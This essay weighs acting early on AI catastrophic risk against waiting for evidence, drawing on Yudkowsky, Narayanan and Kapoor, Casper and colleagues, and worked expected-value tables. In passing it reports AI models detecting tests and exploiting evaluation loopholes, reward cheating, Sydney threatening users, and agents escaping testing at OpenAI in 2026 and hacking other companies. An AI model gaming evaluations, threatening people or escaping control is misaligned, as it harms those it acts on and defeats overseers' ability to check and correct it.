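| China's emergency planning | Continuous monitoring | The state | Duties during an emergency | Public plans, with few catastrophic thresholds |

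Of the four, evidence is the best supplied. The largest gap is the lack of an authority that could order several competing companies to stop together. Such an authority would also remove Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing its pledge. OpenAI and Anthropic called for an international body in June 2026. OpenAI wanted it to make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

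Mengesha proposes a public registry that governments could set up sooner. Laboratories, cloud providers and public agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. They might also put up money that they would forfeit if they failed to act when their own conditions for acting were met. The registry might keep some plans confidential, so the public wouldn't necessarily know what each company had promised. But companies that knew their rivals' plans would have less reason to fear stopping alone, and a company that quietly changed its plan would have to explain itself to the others.

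## When is it better to act early, and when to wait for evidence?

Setting up an authority that could stop several AI companies at once would take years, even if governments agreed to it tomorrow. In the meantime, researchers, companies and officials have to choose between acting on the evidence they have and waiting for more. Yudkowsky argues for acting, but whether he is right in a particular case depends on how serious the action's downsides are, how useful it is this early, and how likely better evidence is to arrive in time.

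### The case against "later"

Nobody who saw Russell's alien fleet coming would put off thinking about it just because it was thirty years away. Yudkowsky adds that people who sincerely meant to start later would have a schedule showing how long before the landing each task had to begin. He concludes that people without a schedule are procrastinating. If they had searched hard for something useful to do and found nothing, he thinks they should be frightened rather than relaxed.

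When to start depends on how long the work takes as well as how near the danger is. Suppose AGI is fifteen years away, and making it safe will take ten years of research by people who first need four years of training. They have to start within a year. If they wait for a clear signal that comes five years before AGI, they will start nine years too late.

The comparison with aliens leaves out the hardest part of the AI problem, because everyone can see the fleet and knows when it will land. A closer match would be a faint radio signal that might come from aliens or from a faulty receiver. It would make sense to pay some astronomers to check the signal and a few other people to plan what to do if it was real, but not to convert every factory to making weapons.

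Acting early has a further advantage when the harm is permanent, because people who wait and turn out to be wrong can't use what they have learned. Harm can be permanent without causing extinction. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can't recall an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download, once it is released. A government that delays the release for six months can still allow or block it afterward, but one that allows the release and waits to see whether the model is dangerous can't undo its decision if it is.

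Yudkowsky also distrusts plans to act later because of what he saw in MIRI's early years, when it was short of money. People who had donated the previous year were likely to donate again, while those who had planned to donate "next year" often put it off again. He gives no figures, and the people who kept putting it off may just have cared less. He also acknowledges exceptions, such as students who gave nothing until they had good jobs. Still, his observation is a reason to doubt that people who plan to respond to a future signal will do so when it comes.

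His remedy was practice. He told students who planned to donate later to give about $5 every three months in the meantime, never giving the same amount or choosing the same organisation twice in a row, so they kept making decisions. He suggested that anyone who intended to work on alignment later should spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best plan they could, and publish it. Anyone who couldn't manage even that would learn something about their intentions.

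### The case for waiting

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case against drastic early action in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as earlier technologies did, and organisations to trust it with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before letting it run a factory.

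Some call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero and that research could tell us. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The outcome was already determined, and further measurements showed that it would miss. A 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because more observation is unlikely to remove the uncertainty. If the risk from misaligned AI is like the risk from the asteroid, waiting for more evidence should be worthwhile.

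The asteroid was an unusually good case for waiting, though. Astronomers could keep measuring it, and their observations didn't change its behavior. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models have become more likely to detect when they are being tested and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Developers keep much of what they know private. The cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, so few outsiders can repeat the work to check it. Governments therefore can't count on time alone to resolve the "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and waiting too long.

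The escape of agents at OpenAI in 2026 partly supports both views. The agents failed during internal testing, when Narayanan and Kapoor would expect failures to appear, but they still managed to hack other companies.

Another reason to wait is that early researchers don't know what kind of AI they are preparing for, so they may work on the wrong problems. The three research agendas that Yudkowsky recommended in 2017 appeared years before ChatGPT, and their record is mixed. MIRI produced two of them and has since shifted its focus from technical research to campaigning for a halt. The third, a 2016 list of practical problems by Amodei and five colleagues, included systems that earn their reward by cheating, which developers still struggle with ten years later. It is therefore reasonable to expect early work to be less useful than later work, but still of some use.

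Early laws can also target the wrong things. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that regulation tends to set categories before anybody knows which ones matter. A law that treats all AI in insurance as high-risk would cover both a program that decides who gets a policy and one that only reads scanned forms. A law that separates fully automated decisions from all others could discourage companies from trying new kinds of human oversight. Barnett had a similar fear about hasty rules.

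In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan give examples from the early internet. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping.

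Courts and officials eventually lifted the encryption restrictions, so the mistake wasn't permanent. AI precautions have been even easier to undo so far. Biden's executive order and Anthropic's promise to pause both lasted less than three years. The fear of bad rules that nobody can repeal may prove justified for detailed laws such as the European Union's, but most of the best-known early measures have been too easy to drop.

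Doing nothing can also have lasting effects. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that early choices about technology and governance can shape what is possible for a long time. An industry that develops without outside inspection may be hard to open to inspectors later.

Others object that a distant danger distracts people from present ones. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, challenged the AI executives who had just signed the statement on extinction. They argued that the executives should shut down their data centres if they thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, and that if the danger was further off, the harm AI was already doing should come first. Several of those executives sound more worried now but have kept their data centres running, so the first part of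 the challenge still stands. The second part is weaker, because a distant danger can be urgent if preparing for it takes a long time. Lazar and colleagues themselves wanted institutions that could handle both present harms and new ones, and building those would be a form of early action.

### A worked example

Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of being real and would cause a loss of 1,000 if it is. The average loss is then 100. Preparation costs 10 and removes 30% of the harm, which saves 30 on average, so acting now gains 30 − 10 = 20.

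The alternative is to wait for a signal. Suppose the signal comes only if the danger is real, and then comes in time with probability q. Someone who waits prepares only when the signal arrives. If q were 1, she would save the same 30 on average but spend the 10 only one time in ten, for an average cost of 1. Both the saving and the cost scale with q, so waiting gains q × (30 − 1), or 29q, on average.

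| | Early work is as good as later work | Early work is half as effective |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from acting now | 20 | 5 |
| Gain from waiting | 29q | 29q |
| Waiting is better if q is above | about 0.69 | about 0.17 |

Waiting succeeds only if a usable signal appears, the person responds to it, and enough time remains. If the chances of these are 70%, 70% and 50%, the chance that waiting succeeds, q, is about 0.25. In that case, acting now is better if early work is fully effective, but waiting is better if early work is half as effective.

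The fire-alarm argument is mainly an argument that q is low. Yudkowsky would put it close to zero for someone who won't act until everyone agrees. But people can choose signals that don't require agreement. A company director can decide to pause if her own staff find that a model is deceiving them, whatever the rest of the industry thinks. Her q may be fairly high if she keeps to her decision, though Yudkowsky's experience with donors makes him doubt that people do.

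The example also assumes that people who wait can catch up. Suppose they could do two rounds of preparation, each costing 10 and removing 30% of the remaining harm, but there is time for only one round between the signal and the danger. Someone who does the first round now and the second after the signal gains 20 + 20q. Someone who waits does only one round and gains 29q. Acting now is better at every value of q, even if the signal is certain to come. This is the argument for starting slow work, such as research and training, early.

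Yudkowsky would dispute the 10% and the 1,000, since he thinks the danger is far more likely and would kill everyone. A higher probability makes waiting less attractive, because waiting helps only by avoiding preparation for a danger that turns out not to exist. At 50%, waiting is better only if q is above about 0.97. People who favour waiting tend to expect higher values of q and less benefit from early work. They would also count the benefits society loses by restricting AI as a downside of acting early.

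Narayanan and Kapoor object to making this kind of calculation at all. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and poker players can work out their odds from the rules of the game, but neither method works for AI catastrophe, so forecasters rely on personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. Nobody knows the effects of most policies either, and a restriction meant to reduce the danger might increase it. People also don't agree on how to weigh the harm of limiting freedom because of a belief that reasonable people reject.

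A calculation like this can't settle what a government should do. In the example, acting now is better than doing nothing if the chance of danger is above about 3.3%, and informed people give estimates well above and well below that. But someone who decides to wait also relies on a view about how likely the danger is and whether a warning will come in time. Writing the numbers down at least helps people see which of these views would have to change to alter the decision.

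### What the missing alarm does not prove

The same numbers illustrate Grace's objection. If the chance that the danger is real is only 1%, preparation would save 3 on average and cost 10, so acting now would lose 7, even if q is zero and no warning will ever come. The lack of an alarm is therefore a reason not to rely on one, but it isn't by itself a reason to act. There will be no fire alarm for an alien invasion either, and most people are right to spend nothing on preparing for an invasion.

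She wants people to correct for social pressure first and then judge the evidence. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 2% chance that the danger is real, but her colleagues laugh at anyone who worries about it, and she decides she would have said 5% without their influence. In the example, this correction changes her decision, because acting now would lose 4 at 2% but gain 5 at 5%. If the correction had raised her estimate from 10% to 15%, she would have acted either way.

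It is hard to know how much to correct for social pressure, or even in which direction. A researcher at Anthropic in late 2026, surrounded by people who talk about extinction, may need to lower their estimate of the risk. Yudkowsky's thought experiment about a world where everyone approves of policy P helps people notice the pressure, but Grace's method also requires them to look at the evidence again afterwards, which may show that they were right to wait.

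### The argument over evidence-based policy

In 2024, a public dispute arose over how much evidence a government needs before it regulates AI. When Newsom vetoed California's strict safety bill that September, he wrote that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), a statement by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers, including Narayanan, similarly called for strong evidence before any "highly committal policy". The researchers feared that major laws would do more harm than good if lawmakers didn't understand the risks.

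Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that if governments demand too much evidence before they act, they may never get it, because companies decide what to publish. Microsoft, for example, never released a public report on why Sydney had threatened its users. Lawyers also advise companies not to let engineers write down the dangers they notice, because the documents could help the other side in court.

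Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries. They print three such calls with the subjects blacked out and ask readers to guess where each came from. The three sources are a doctor who testified to Congress about smoking in 1965, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a 2024 letter opposing the California bill. S. J. Green, who had led research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay".

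The resemblance is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay. Casper and colleagues say that five of the seventeen people who wrote the 2024 statement had company ties that it didn't disclose. But the resemblance doesn't show that the danger is real, because people use the same words to ask for more evidence about imaginary dangers.

Their most useful contribution is to distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules affect how developers do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. A lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, which will produce the evidence.

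They list fifteen such measures, including registering the most advanced models with the government, having outsiders assess the risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine. Britain, Canada and the United States had each adopted only one, a government institute to study AI.

If a registration rule covers the wrong company, that company has to fill in unnecessary forms. Casper and colleagues call this risk practically negligible compared with the harm that AI could do. They may be understating the burden if the number of forms grows, but it is clearly a smaller mistake than banning a useful product. Some critics fear that the information collected will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers.

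The two sides have since moved closer. By July 2025, Bommasani and many others who wrote the 2024 statement were urging governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about safety, and protect independent researchers from legal threats. They also acknowledged that industries had used appeals to evidence to justify doing nothing. Two months later, Newsom signed SB 53, which is mostly process rules. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) again asked governments to set up reporting that would generate evidence.

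Collecting evidence can still become a way to avoid a decision. If incident reports doubled every year, some officials would call that a crisis, while others would say companies had become better at reporting. Process rules make a signal more likely, but somebody still has to decide how to respond, preferably by setting triggers for action in advance.

### When warnings come to nothing

Acting early often involves warning people, and a warning that seems false can make them less willing to listen to the next one. Some people who feared extinction from AI raised this problem in 2023, soon after the subject had become respectable. They thought that if dangerous AI was more than ten years away, the current warnings might look silly by 2028. People would remember them the way they remember *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book that warned of economic collapse. Politicians who had risked their reputations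 would be embarrassed and harder to win back just as the danger became serious.

Others replied that AI would keep doing impressive things, so few people would conclude that the worry was unfounded. A third group expected years of useful and apparently harmless AI to make the public more complacent. The second view has held up best so far, since more prominent people are worried in 2026 than in 2023. But some of the new warnings include dates. According to a September headline, Coxon claimed that AI could kill us all by 2030. If nothing terrible has happened by 2031, his critics will certainly bring up that claim.

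Even an accurate warning will usually seem false if the danger is unlikely. If experts correctly give a disaster a 10% chance, nothing will happen nine times out of ten. People trust weather forecasters who say "10%" because they can compare hundreds of forecasts with the weather. They can't do this for AGI, so they will probably judge the experts by a single outcome.

In the worked example, suppose that a false warning reduces the payoff by 10 because people lose trust. The warning has a 90% chance of being false, so acting now gains 20 − 9 = 11. Waiting is then better if q is above about 0.38, compared with 0.69 before. The loss of trust therefore reverses the decision only if q is already fairly high. Much of the loss is also avoidable. A laboratory can improve its security or fund research without telling anyone that catastrophe is near, and people who do speak publicly can say that they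 don't know when the danger will come.

### Different actions need different evidence

There are different ways to act on AI, though people often argue about whether to act as if it were a single choice. The table below gives made-up numbers for four kinds of action, assuming the same danger as before, with a loss of 1,000.

| Action | Cost | Gain if the danger is real | Worthwhile if the chance of danger is above |
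|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 1 | 87 | about 1% |
| Research | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Reversible rules | 10 | 300 | about 3% |
| A worldwide halt | 200 | 800 | 25% |

Monitoring does little good by itself, but it makes a timely signal more likely. If it raises q from 0.3 to 0.6, someone who plans to wait gains 0.3 × 290, or 87, when the danger is real. People who want to wait for evidence therefore have especially strong reason to support monitoring, because their plan depends on it.

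Weak evidence is also enough to justify research, because unsuccessful research usually wastes only some money and a few careers. Research carries some risk, since a better understanding of AI can help companies build more capable systems, but it is still the easiest action to defend while experts disagree.

Reversible rules, such as requiring outsiders to test a model before its release, need somewhat more evidence. Lawmakers can reduce the harm from a mistake by making a rule expire after a few years unless they renew it. They can also start with modest limits, as governments did in the ozone treaty.

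With these numbers, a halt needs much stronger evidence, because everyone would lose the benefits of better AI for as long as it lasted. It would also do less good if some countries ignored it. But the probability needed to justify a halt depends heavily on the size of the loss. If the loss were 100,000 instead of 1,000, a probability of 0.25% would be enough. Someone who counts all the people who would never be born after an extinction could justify almost any sacrifice, even if the probability were tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that such calculations tend to give absurd results when the loss is infinite. A supporter of a halt makes a stronger case by arguing that the probability is high.

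Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that an intervention should need stronger justification if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency decree. By these criteria, they think testing before release needs fairly little justification and export controls on chips need a modest amount, but a licensing system that let officials decide which models companies could release would need much more.

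By these standards, a halt might be less extraordinary than it seems. It would be precautionary. Kapoor and Narayanan mostly have misuse in mind, where a company makes a tool and a criminal does the harm, but if a misaligned model caused a disaster, the company that built it would be directly responsible. And if elected legislatures approved the halt through a treaty, it wouldn't bypass normal government.

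They would rather build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power companies find weaknesses in their software. Such measures would be useful even if AI never became very dangerous, so people who disagree about the risk can support them. The measures would help much less against an AI that nobody could control, because society can recover only if people survive and are in charge.

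Some measures also reduce one danger but worsen the other. Narayanan and Kapoor favour releasing open models, which would spread defensive tools and power more widely, but they admit that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would go ahead cautiously and be ready to change course. But nobody can recall an open model, so this is one of the few policies on their list that a government couldn't reverse if they turned out to be wrong.

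A government that isn't convinced by the case for a halt can still build the capacity to carry one out, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* recommends. Building that capacity would cost far less than a halt, so much weaker evidence would justify it. It would also make waiting safer, because officials could respond quickly if a clear warning came.
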